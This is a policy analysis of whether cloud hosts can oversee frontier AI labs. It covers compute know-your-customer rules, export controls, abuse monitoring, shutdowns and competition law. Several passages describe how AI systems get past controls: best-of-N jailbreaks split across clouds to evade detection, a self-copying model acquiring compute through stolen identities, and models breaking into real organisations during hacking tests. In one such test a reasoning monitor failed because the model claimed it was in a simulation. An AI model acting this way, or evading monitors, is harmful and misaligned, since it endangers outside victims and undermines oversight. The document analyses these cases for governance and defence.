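Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because of how it regulated developers. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. California's later law on frontier developers, SB 53, left out the duties for hosts.

The diffusion rule dealt with a different problem, that a foreign company could train a model on American machines and then take it home. The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by its Bureau of Industry and Security, put export controls on the weights of some advanced models. A host that knowingly helped a customer export such a model without a licence could be guilty of aiding a violation. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global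 AI Diffusion* (2025), hosts in that position were supposed to ask about the customer's plans and apply for a licence if necessary.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department made know-your-customer checks a condition of some chip sales. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the department began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them. To get a licence, the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and the company receiving the chips must screen remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. Introl also reports that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22.

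### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American export controls did not stop a data centre in, say, Malaysia from renting chips to a Chinese company that wasn't allowed to import them, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments.

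Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule also applies if the data centre's owner takes on such customers later. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

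"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's units are its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The chip in the example would have 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units, so the limit is 750 chips. A developer with 750 chips would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore applies to projects far smaller than the training of a frontier model, including large inference services.

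The threshold is easier to apply than Egan and Heim's. A host knows from the start how many chips it is supplying and doesn't need to estimate how heavily they are used. It also doesn't have to know what the customer is doing, only who ultimately owns the customer. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres count together if they are networked to work as one system, so a host can't avoid the rule by dividing a cluster between two linked buildings. But a Chinese company might still be able to rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected hosts.

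A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia may also be outside the new rule, because American regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country. Egan and Heim's scheme would have covered that company. Wiley says the rule narrows but does not entirely reverse Commerce's old position that remote use is not an export.

### What if a frontier model needs less computing?

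Biden's order, SB 1047 and the diffusion rule all used 10²⁶ operations to pick out the most powerful models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with less than this, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ on its own might miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains its models more efficiently.

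A rule that counted each training run separately would therefore have missed most of the year's Claude models, though counting all of a customer's computing would still have identified Anthropic. At the rates in the example, the roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents that Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 would do 10²⁶ operations in about 58 hours. A host that supplied a tenth of those chips would reach the same total in 24 days.

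The disclosure matters more for developers that nobody is watching. If a strong model takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a developer needs 6,000 chips instead of 20,000 to train it in 145 days. The developer would also need to know how to train that efficiently, which Anthropic used a great deal of computing to learn. McCandlish stressed that computing is still an important basis for AI research. But a developer that stole Anthropic's methods, or hired people who knew them, could skip much of that research.

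backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news "really bad" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. He gave the example of Fable 5 needing 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If newer methods were three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ to match it. On those figures the old threshold would only just catch a model as capable as Fable 5, and one more improvement in efficiency would put such a model below it.

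Egan and Heim wanted regular reviews because they expected this problem. Their starting threshold was also lower than the one lawmakers chose, since outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. But a lower threshold would cover many more customers. Any company that kept about 800 of the example's chips busy for a year would reach 10²⁵ operations, even if it only used them to run a customer service chatbot.

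### Privacy, cost and evasion

Cloud companies promise their customers privacy, and customers may fear that these checks would weaken it. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only chip-hours, order details and identity documents, so a cloud company would never have to open a customer's files. This is a good answer to concerns about data, but a lab might worry more about revealing its plans. If Google had to ask Anthropic, a competitor, what a new cluster was for, Google might learn when Anthropic planned to train its next model.

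Sharing records between hosts would make this worse, and American competition law may restrict it. Egan and Heim suggest using private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Hosts such as Amazon and Google would still learn something about each shared customer. They could instead send their totals to a government office to add up, but that office would then have a detailed record of how much computing every lab was using.

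Cost is a reasonable worry because KYC is expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. They expect KYC for computing to cost much less because it would involve only a few hosts and a few very large customers. That argument was persuasive when the threshold covered a handful of models, but it would be weaker at 10²⁵, which would cover more of them. Even so, a company spending about $14 million on chips could presumably afford to comply.

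The government would also have to pay for enforcement, since hosts might otherwise ignore the rule. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reporting then rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive. Many had split their cash into deposits below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring that Congress eventually made a crime. AI developers could similarly avoid reporting by splitting a training run among hosts. Egan and Heim propose spot checks, rewards for whistleblowers and serious fines.

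Developers that leave the system altogether are harder to deal with. A developer could rent from a host in a country without such rules, and Egan and Heim accept that the United States might drive customers abroad if it acted alone. A developer could also buy its own chips, as Meta and SpaceX have done, and then no host could check it. Egan and Heim leave open the possibility of extending the rules to companies that use their own machines, but those companies would be reporting on themselves.

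KYC rules would therefore make secret training slower and more expensive, but not impossible. They would be most useful against a developer that needed thousands of chips quickly and couldn't afford to buy them.

### What the rules add once a model is in use

Egan and Heim left inference out of their know-your-customer scheme, and identity checks seem unlikely to add much for the largest labs. Amazon already knows who Anthropic is, because the two companies have signed a contract worth at least $110 billion. It knows much less about the people who use Claude. Even when a bank uses Claude through Bedrock, Amazon knows which bank is paying but not which of the bank's employees or customers are typing the questions.

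The lab would have to check those people itself. Anthropic might have been able to keep Fable available to Americans in June 2026 if it could have reliably checked users' nationality. But checking every user of a popular chatbot would be KYC on the scale of a bank, so the argument that only a few customers would be affected would no longer apply. It would also be intrusive, since people ask chatbots about their health and their marriages. Labs can more easily check the users of their most dangerous models if they limit access to a few organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

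Checks by hosts might be more useful against someone who runs a stolen model, or one whose weights anyone can download. They have no lab to answer to but may still need to rent chips, though not many. A model with a trillion weights fits in the memory of 32 H100s. Even at the rates in the example, those chips would do only about 4 × 10²³ operations in a year, or 0.4% of 10²⁶. Thirty-two chips is also well below the 750 in the November rule.

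A host could notice this customer only by checking everyone who rented a few servers. The 2021 order was a step toward such checks, at least for foreigners, and Egan and Heim suggested building on it with light checks for all customers and detailed ones for the largest. A light check wouldn't reveal that the model was stolen, but if someone used the model in an attack, investigators would have a name to start from, unless the customer had used a false identity.

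Identity checks could also make it harder for an AI system to rent machines for itself. Egan and Heim mention that a model might spread like a computer worm and look for more computing power so it can copy itself. If every account had to belong to a verified person or company, the model would need to steal an identity, take over an existing account or persuade someone to help.

None of these checks would stop a dangerous model that a well-known lab was openly selling. SB 1047 came closest. It would have required operators of large clusters to be able to promptly shut down all the machines a customer was using "to train or operate" models, but it didn't specify when they should do so.

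## Can hosts serve as a safety check on AI labs?

A lab that has spent months and a lot of money on a model has strong reasons to release it, and many of the people who test the model work for the lab. Hosts are outsiders, so a lab's chief executive can't overrule or fire their engineers. There are few hosts, so a government or a worried researcher knows whom to call. Hosts can also act fast, as AWS did in June 2026 when it cut off two Claude models within about four hours of the government's letter to Anthropic. They already look for abuse on their own model platforms.

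This is a good argument for letting hosts stop a danger that someone else has identified, but a much weaker one for relying on them to find the danger or judge how serious it is.

### How hosts look for abuse

For OpenAI's models in Foundry, Microsoft looks for repeated misuse more than for single bad requests. When its software finds signs of a pattern, a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's answers may be selected for review. Another AI model normally reviews the sample first, and authorised employees read it if necessary. An earlier Microsoft guide said customers would usually get a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access, unless the abuse was severe or kept happening.

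When AWS suspects a customer of misusing Bedrock, it emails the customer to ask how they are using the service. It may suspend a customer that doesn't reply, even without proof of misuse. Google also contacts customers, and for its ordinary Gemini models it stores prompts only after a classifier flags something suspicious.

The companies exempt some customers from part of this monitoring.

| Models | Who reviews flagged material | Which customers can avoid it |
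|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry | AI first, then Microsoft employees | Those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme may apply, but automated checks can continue |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | Software, then possibly AWS employees | Those in a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, until 31 December 2026 |
| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | Software, then Google employees | Those with a negotiated "Master Agreement", automatically |
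| Claude Fable and Mythos, and recent GPT models, on Google Cloud | Google's and the lab's software, then Google employees | Those whose project the lab approves, if it offers an exemption for that model |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Fable and Mythos customers must accept 30 days' storage |

Most of these exemptions favour large customers. Microsoft, for example, accepts applications only from customers that its account teams manage or that belong to an eligible programme. This is partly sensible, because customers with account managers are less likely to be criminals. But a large customer such as a bank has thousands of employees, and a thief who stole one of their logins would get less scrutiny than someone who had just opened a small account.

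Exempting customers from having their requests stored also makes some attacks harder to detect. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Each request may look harmless, so the host has to store them and examine them together. An attacker could respond by spreading the requests across Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry, so that each company sees only part of the pattern.

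Anthropic monitors the services it runs. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted attempts to misuse Claude for cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and other purposes between December 2025 and August 2026. But Anthropic can't see prompts on Bedrock, so if AWS doesn't monitor them, nobody does. This is the clearest case of a host adding something the lab can't do itself.

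Customers press hosts to inspect less of their data. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a big Dutch bank, doesn't allow Claude through Foundry because of where the data may go. Microsoft had similar worries as a customer. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* relays a report that Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable in June while its lawyers studied the storage rules.

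### Five situations

Hosts designed this monitoring to catch customers who break the rules, not to check labs. The answers to the five questions about practical control differ greatly depending on who is causing the danger.

| Situation | Does the host know? | Can it act? | May it act? | Would it act? | Could the activity continue elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer misuses a model on the host's platform | Often | Yes, by closing one account | Yes | Probably | Yes, on another cloud |
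| An AI agent attacks outsiders | Perhaps, from network traffic or a complaint | Yes, by cutting its connection | Usually | Probably, after a complaint | Yes, if someone restarts it |
| A thief runs stolen weights on rented machines | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes, on a few dozen chips |
| A lab defies a lawful order | Yes, because the government would tell it | Yes | Usually | Probably | Only on machines that the order doesn't reach |
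| A lab uses an unreleased model internally | Hardly ever | Only by stopping other work too | Doubtful | Unlikely | Yes |

Hosts can act most easily against misuse on their own platforms. If a customer uses Claude on Bedrock to write extortion emails, AWS may have the emails, can close the account without affecting other customers, and loses only one customer's fees. Evidence of misuse can also reveal a fault in the model. If AWS saw the same jailbreak working in hundreds of accounts, it would have a good reason to warn Anthropic, much as it warned the company after AWS's own researchers found the flaw in Fable.

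A thief with stolen weights is much harder to spot. The host has promised not to look inside rented machines, and confidential computing would hide a thief's work as well as it hides a lab's. Searching for known files wouldn't help much either, because a thief could change a few weights slightly, which would give the files new fingerprints and leave the model almost as good. Once the police or the lab had identified the account, though, the host would have no commercial reason to protect it. The thief would lose the machines but probably keep a copy of the weights.

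Hosts may be most valuable when a lab defies a lawful order. Suppose Anthropic had refused to withdraw Fable in June and a court had upheld the order. The hosts could have acted on the ruling without having to find the flaw or judge its seriousness. Stopping Fable might have meant also stopping other Claude models on the same machines. Anthropic would have known this, so the threat of a shutdown would probably have been enough to make it comply. The same threat wouldn't work against Meta or SpaceX, which own their machines.

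Internal use is the hardest case for a host to check. A lab may have its newest model write code and run experiments for months before the public sees it. The host would probably learn of a danger only from an employee of the lab. To act, it would have to find a term that the lab had broken and stop a large part of the lab's work. The lab could then move the model to a smaller cloud company, since a few thousand employees need far fewer chips than the public does. The law doesn't help the host much. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU's AI Act covers most internal use, but that nobody has worked out in detail how to apply its duties while a model is running.

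### What a host could have noticed in Anthropic's incidents

Agents are the least certain of the five cases, and Anthropic has published unusually detailed evidence about them. Between July and September 2026 it disclosed four incidents in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents. In the tests, Claude was asked to find a secret on a fictional network and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside systems ran it. An unreleased research model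 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. In September Anthropic added a case from January involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so a host with an early warning would have had time to act. But the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic didn't find the January case until August.

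An agent's work can involve several hosts. The model runs on AI chips in one data centre, the commands it writes may run on an ordinary server elsewhere, and the victim's system may be on a third company's cloud. In these incidents, the owner of the chips would have seen only that the model was busy. The owner of the server, whom Anthropic didn't name in either account, could have seen the connections Claude made without needing to read any prompts.

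The scan of 9,000 targets was the best clue. A server that contacts thousands of unrelated systems looks like an attacker's, and a host can detect this automatically. The host might have assumed that a security company was doing its normal work, since an outside testing partner, Irregular, had built the exercise. Even so, a routine email asking about the scan could have ended the incident by alerting Irregular or Anthropic that the machine was online.

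The other attacks would have been harder for a host to spot. Opus 4.7 concentrated on one company, and Mythos 5's upload would have looked like any other developer's. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour. They could examine the package, whereas a host would normally see only that a server had sent encrypted data to PyPI.

A host also can't tell from network traffic whether a connection is a mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the live internet, and the model then took unauthorised actions there.

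Anthropic had much better evidence than any host. It first searched records of 141,006 test runs, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It also checked which of its safeguards would have caught the three main incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers on the public version of Fable 5 would have blocked all three. Anthropic had switched such classifiers off for the tests to measure what the models could do.

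However, one set of monitors that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated that claim as true. A host watching the network has less information, but it wouldn't have read the claim. Its alarms could therefore be useful even to a lab with far better monitoring, because the two kinds of monitoring would tend to fail in different ways.

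### Can hosts oversee models in use?

Ansari's paper on this question reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models during inference. Existing commercial technology supports 15 of them, including usage counts, output filters, limits on how many requests a customer can send, and off-switches. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed on five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

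These ratings record only whether a working product exists. Ansari then assessed each method against 12 kinds of adversary: a developer, a deployer, a user and someone who fine-tunes or builds on the model, each at three levels of capability. The off-switch was relevant to nine of the 12, and was adequate against two, partly adequate against five and inadequate against two. None of the 20 methods was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

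The deployer is whoever serves the model to users. On Bedrock that is AWS, but a lab that rents machines is its own deployer and operates most of these tools itself. Ansari does find that platforms have one advantage, because controls outside the model, such as a limit on requests, can still work after a user fine-tunes away the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that oversight during use may become more important because users can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more computing power for each task. Nine of the 11 authors work at Google DeepMind. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A lab can't test every combination of tools and computing power before release.

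They are nevertheless doubtful about monitoring by cloud companies. Customer checks may conflict with privacy law. Reading requests at the necessary scale may be neither legal nor commercially viable, and for customers who rent machines it might first require advances in confidential computing. A host could instead look for unusual bursts of computing, since searching a large body of code for security flaws can take a lot of it, but honest customers may soon use just as much.

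Goemans and colleagues think these methods would work best together, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a platform has a million customers, of whom 100 are trying to build cyberweapons. A classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 0.1% of the honest customers, or about 1,000, so only about one in 12 flagged customers is guilty. Now suppose the host investigates only the flagged customers who also show a burst of computing, and that 60% of the guilty ones and 5% of the honest ones do. Investigating the resulting 54 guilty customers and 50 honest ones would use reviewers' time much better and intrude less on privacy, but 46 of the 100 guilty customers would escape.

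Another proposal would have hosts enforce a general pause in training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments agree on a limit to the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Chips would have built-in caps or need licences, a registry would track them from the factory, and sellers of computing power would check their customers. Inspectors would audit supply chains and usage records. A panel of experts could lower the limit when new methods produced equally capable models with less computing power.

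This would prevent a lab that one host turned away from going to another, which no host can do alone. It would also spare hosts from deciding which training runs are too dangerous. But it depends on an international agreement, and Al Ramiah and colleagues don't assume that governments are ready to make one. It would also do little about models that already exist, such as those in Anthropic's incidents.

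### Are hosts good judges of danger?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also build AI models, and have published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research group SaferAI, scored 12 such frameworks. The hosts scored lower than the two labs that depend on them most.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon |
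|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 22% | 7% | 11% |
| Analysing risks | 21% | 28% | 21% | 13% | 16% |
| Treating risks | 41% | 38% | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 25% | 21% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 18% |

Stelling and colleagues used 65 criteria, based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave the four areas equal weight. A company got 0% on a criterion that its document didn't cover, 50% for a decent account with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The standard was deliberately demanding, and a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

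The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may differ from what they do. A company could also score well for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high. Some of the documents have changed since the assessment closed. Anthropic, for example, replaced its policy in February 2026. Other ratings also cover research and published test results, and can rank companies very differently. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, while SaferAI gave them 21% and 20%.

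None of this directly measures how well Amazon would judge Claude, because Amazon's framework is about its own models. But if a company has promised little about when it would stop its own models, it is hard to trust its judgment about when to stop another company's. Google DeepMind's 12% for governance is especially concerning because that area covers who makes the decisions and who can challenge them.

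These weaknesses matter a great deal if a host has to weigh a disputed safety test by itself, but little when it is closing a thief's account or carrying out a court order. The host could hire experts or ask a government institute to repeat the test, but then it would be relying on someone else's judgement.

### What a sudden stop would cost

A host that acts on a false alarm can do serious harm. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned nearly $130 million a day, and its customers presumably thought Claude was worth at least what they paid. If every host cut off Claude for three days, Anthropic and its customers would together lose something like $380 million, less whatever customers saved by switching to other models. In money alone, a 1% chance of preventing $10 billion of damage, worth $100 million, wouldn't justify the stop, but a 5% chance, worth $500 million, would. In the first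 hours of an emergency, nobody is likely to know which probability is closer to the truth.

Financial estimates also leave out some of the most important harms. If a hospital lost the model it uses to write up consultations, its doctors could go back to typing, but they would see fewer patients that day. A clinic whose software used the model to flag urgent test results might not notice immediately that the flags had stopped. There is little evidence about how often hospitals depend on a single model in this way.

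Ordinary content filters already cause small versions of this problem. Azure's filters were removing clinical phrases from one healthcare organisation's transcripts. A respondent on a Microsoft Learn forum advised the organisation to apply for modified filters and to keep clinicians checking the transcripts in the meantime. That kind of manual backup would also help an organisation cope if the whole model became unavailable.

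AWS tells public bodies to check whether a model's maker permits their intended use before they spend engineering time on it, but they can't plan for a sudden stop this way, even if they have followed every rule. Customers who lost Fable in June could fall back on older Claude models because the order covered only two models. If Anthropic's hosts had shut down the machines it uses, customers would have lost those older models too.

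Better identity checks would make narrower stops possible, and might have done so in June. But *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) notes that there are almost no identity checks around frontier models.

A host can limit the harm most easily on its own platform. When it rents out machines instead, it usually has to stop much more, so it would need stronger evidence before acting and is less likely to have it.

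## To whom do the hosts answer?

A host that can stop a dangerous model can also stop a safe one for its own reasons. Amazon would not need a public authority's approval to cut off Claude and might never have to publish its reasons, though Anthropic could go to arbitration or court. Competition authorities, researchers and governments outside the United States have raised similar concerns.

### Landlord, investor, reseller and rival

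Amazon has conflicting interests in Anthropic. It gains when Anthropic grows, because it rents computing to Anthropic and has invested in it, but it also builds competing models and might gain when Anthropic's next model is late. If a chip shipment were delayed, Amazon might have enough machines for only two of Anthropic, OpenAI and its own AI team. It could give a plausible technical reason for any choice, and whoever had to wait would find that reason hard to check.

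Each role also gives Amazon information that is useful in another. It learns how many machines Anthropic wants long before the public hears of a new model, and it can see from Bedrock's sales which customers prefer Claude. Both would be useful to a team planning a competing product. Contracts or internal rules may keep the information from that team, but outsiders can't see them.

Regulators have begun to treat these ties as a source of market power. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) found that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", meaning that businesses now choose a cloud partly for the models it sells. According to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority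 (CMA) thought in 2025 that AI had so far had little influence on cloud competition, but expected its influence to grow because cloud companies and model developers work so closely together.

Campaigners go further. In the Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, Max von Thun, the group's Europe director, accuses Amazon and Microsoft of using their dominance to "lock in customers, lock out competitors, and extract rents".

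Most of this evidence concerns ordinary cloud customers, such as a retailer that would find it expensive to leave Azure. There seems to be no public case of a host threatening to suspend a lab's service unless it changed a model or paid more. A private threat might never become public, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. The argument about labs is therefore based mainly on what hosts could do and why they might want to.

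### Where the chips are

Foreign governments also worry about where the machines are, because a state can enforce its rules more easily on those inside its borders. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), investigated which states have suitable machines. They listed every cloud region (a cluster of linked data centres that customers can choose by location) run by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023. They recorded which Nvidia AI chips customers could rent in each, and interviewed ten experts about the results.

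The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries and territories. Only 101 of them, in 30 of those countries and territories, offered any of the chips. The H100 was the newest at the time, the A100 dated from 2020 and the V100 from 2017.

| Location | Regions with AI chips | Regions with A100s | Regions with H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| China | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| 37 other countries and territories | 52 | 21 | 1 |

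Lehdonvirta and his co-authors call places with chips suited to training the "Compute North". The "Compute South" has chips better suited to inference, and the "Compute Desert" has no AI chips on a public cloud. The labels don't correspond to geography or national wealth. Seventeen places offered A100s or H100s. Thirteen, including Switzerland and Taiwan, offered only V100s. Norway and Spain had cloud regions but no AI chips in them. Most countries had no cloud region.

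The census recorded whether a region offered a type of chip, but not how many it had. Hosts treat those numbers as highly confidential, but the experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more of each type. The census also left out Google's TPUs and companies' private clusters. The industry has grown so much since 2023 that individual countries may now belong in a different group.

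A more recent count shows an even larger American lead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) estimated that about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity was under American control. It counted the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s for the United States as of October 2025, 231,000 for China, and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies combined. These totals must leave out many chips, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in December. The proportions may be more reliable than the totals, but only if the missing chips are distributed among countries in a similar way.

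Location also gives a government less control than the North–South division might suggest. A government can often stop a model that runs on its territory but can't keep it running. All six companies in the census are American or Chinese, so nearly every cloud region outside those two countries belonged to a foreign company. Sweden could inspect a data centre on its territory or order its owner to switch off a machine. But when Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw Fable in June 2026, the model became unavailable in AWS's Swedish region too.

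### How allies responded to the June withdrawal

*Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Rennolds, 2026) quotes several European politicians who treated the withdrawal as a warning about dependence on the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said a nation that relied on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns said hospitals had been piloting the model. Most of those quoted were out of office, but Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, said Europe couldn't remain an open market for technologies that others controlled.

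European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier accepted that such models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that measures against them should not discriminate against partners. In a statement quoted in The News International's *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision* (2026), he added that the withdrawal showed why Europe needed more "technological sovereignty". Canadian prime minister Mark Carney blamed over-reliance on a few models. He said in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", but that countries would be at fault if they didn't diversify.

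Britain and the EU at first responded mostly through diplomacy. They asked for exemptions from the order, and American and European officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but Washington promised nothing, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led programme to secure AI supply chains, while the controls were still in force. Commerce later lifted the controls, though it can withdraw access again. The EU then sought access to Mythos and sent a delegation to plan regular talks on technology.

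The best-documented plans for domestic computing predate the crisis. Global Government Forum's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty* (2026) reports that Britain launched a £500 million fund for its AI companies in April. Canada announced a $2.3 billion strategy on 4 June, eight days before the withdrawal. The strategy included a national supercomputer and described dependence on foreign clouds as a vulnerability, according to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. The withdrawal strengthened the case for these programmes, but there is little evidence yet that it changed what governments build. The G7 Research Group concluded from the G7's June summit in Evian that members intended to pursue both sovereignty and cooperation.

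Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Fortune (2026) that every country needs an "infrastructure champion", a domestic company that controls the chips, power and data centres. Without one, he argued, a country can't be sure that a foreign company or regulator won't cut it off. Gomez has a commercial interest in this argument, because Cohere sells AI to governments that want an alternative to the American labs. He concedes that most countries can't afford to own everything and will need alliances.

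A domestic host alone wouldn't have kept Fable available in Canada. Suppose a Canadian company had been running the model in Toronto under a contract with Anthropic. Commerce could still have ordered Anthropic to end foreign access, and Anthropic would have asked the Canadian company to switch the model off. The company might have had the weights and the machines but no right to keep running the model. To avoid this, Canada would also need a model that no American company could withdraw, either from a Canadian lab or with weights that anyone may use. If that model ran on AWS, an American order to AWS could stop it, but its owner could restart it on other machines.

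Products sold as "sovereign" often provide only part of this. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) found that the big technology companies' versions often change how customers depend on them without ending that dependence. Most smaller companies in this market also build on foreign technology. The paper recommends that governments aim for more choice instead of complete independence, for example by using open-source AI. In June, a hospital with a weaker open model on local machines could have kept working.

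### What competition and switching rules would change

The CMA spent nearly two years investigating the cloud market. Its final decision in July 2025 recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", according to its *Cloud services market investigation*. That status would have let the CMA impose binding rules on the companies' prices, licences and compatibility with rivals' services. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided against opening strategic market status investigations for now, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*.

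The board instead accepted promises from the two companies on interoperability and on egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud. Tech Policy Press notes that the promises are not binding. The CMA also decided to investigate Microsoft's business software, but that inquiry doesn't cover Azure or AWS.

The EU may go further. Its Digital Markets Act puts special duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses rely on to reach their customers. In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that AWS and Azure are gatekeepers, even though neither meets the Act's usual size thresholds. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission had drafted the decision and planned to adopt it in November. By early December the Commission had apparently not announced its adoption. If it adopts the decision,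 the companies will have six months to comply. The Commission's two inquiries do not cover Google Cloud, although Google is one of Anthropic's main hosts and the strongest rival to Anthropic among them.

The Next Web's *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers* (2026) lists the likely duties: making services work with competitors' services, limiting lock-in and not favouring the gatekeeper's own products. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. The most useful duty for a lab may be one that gets less attention, the Act's ban on using non-public data that business customers generate on a gatekeeper's service to compete with them. Amazon would therefore have to keep a lab's usage data away from the team building Amazon's own models.

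A separate law, the EU's Data Act, has made it easier to change cloud providers since September 2025. A host can't require more than two months' notice before a customer starts to switch. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, hosts may no longer charge switching fees, including egress fees.

Egress fees, which cloud providers charge for moving data out, matter much less to a large lab than to most businesses. At, say, 9 cents a gigabyte, a lab would pay $180 to move the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model and $900,000 to move ten million gigabytes of training data. Even the larger sum is trivial for a company that has promised Amazon $110 billion. The Data Act doesn't clearly cancel that kind of minimum commitment, and a lab that switched would still need chips at its new host.

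| Measure | State in early December 2026 | What it would change for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| CMA cloud inquiry | Finished; Amazon and Microsoft have made non-binding promises | Cheaper data transfers and somewhat easier use of several clouds |
| Digital Markets Act | Preliminary finding against AWS and Azure; final decision apparently still to come | Limits on how a host uses the lab's data or favours its own models |
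| Data Act | In force; charges for switching end in January 2027 | A right to move within set periods, but no replacement chips |

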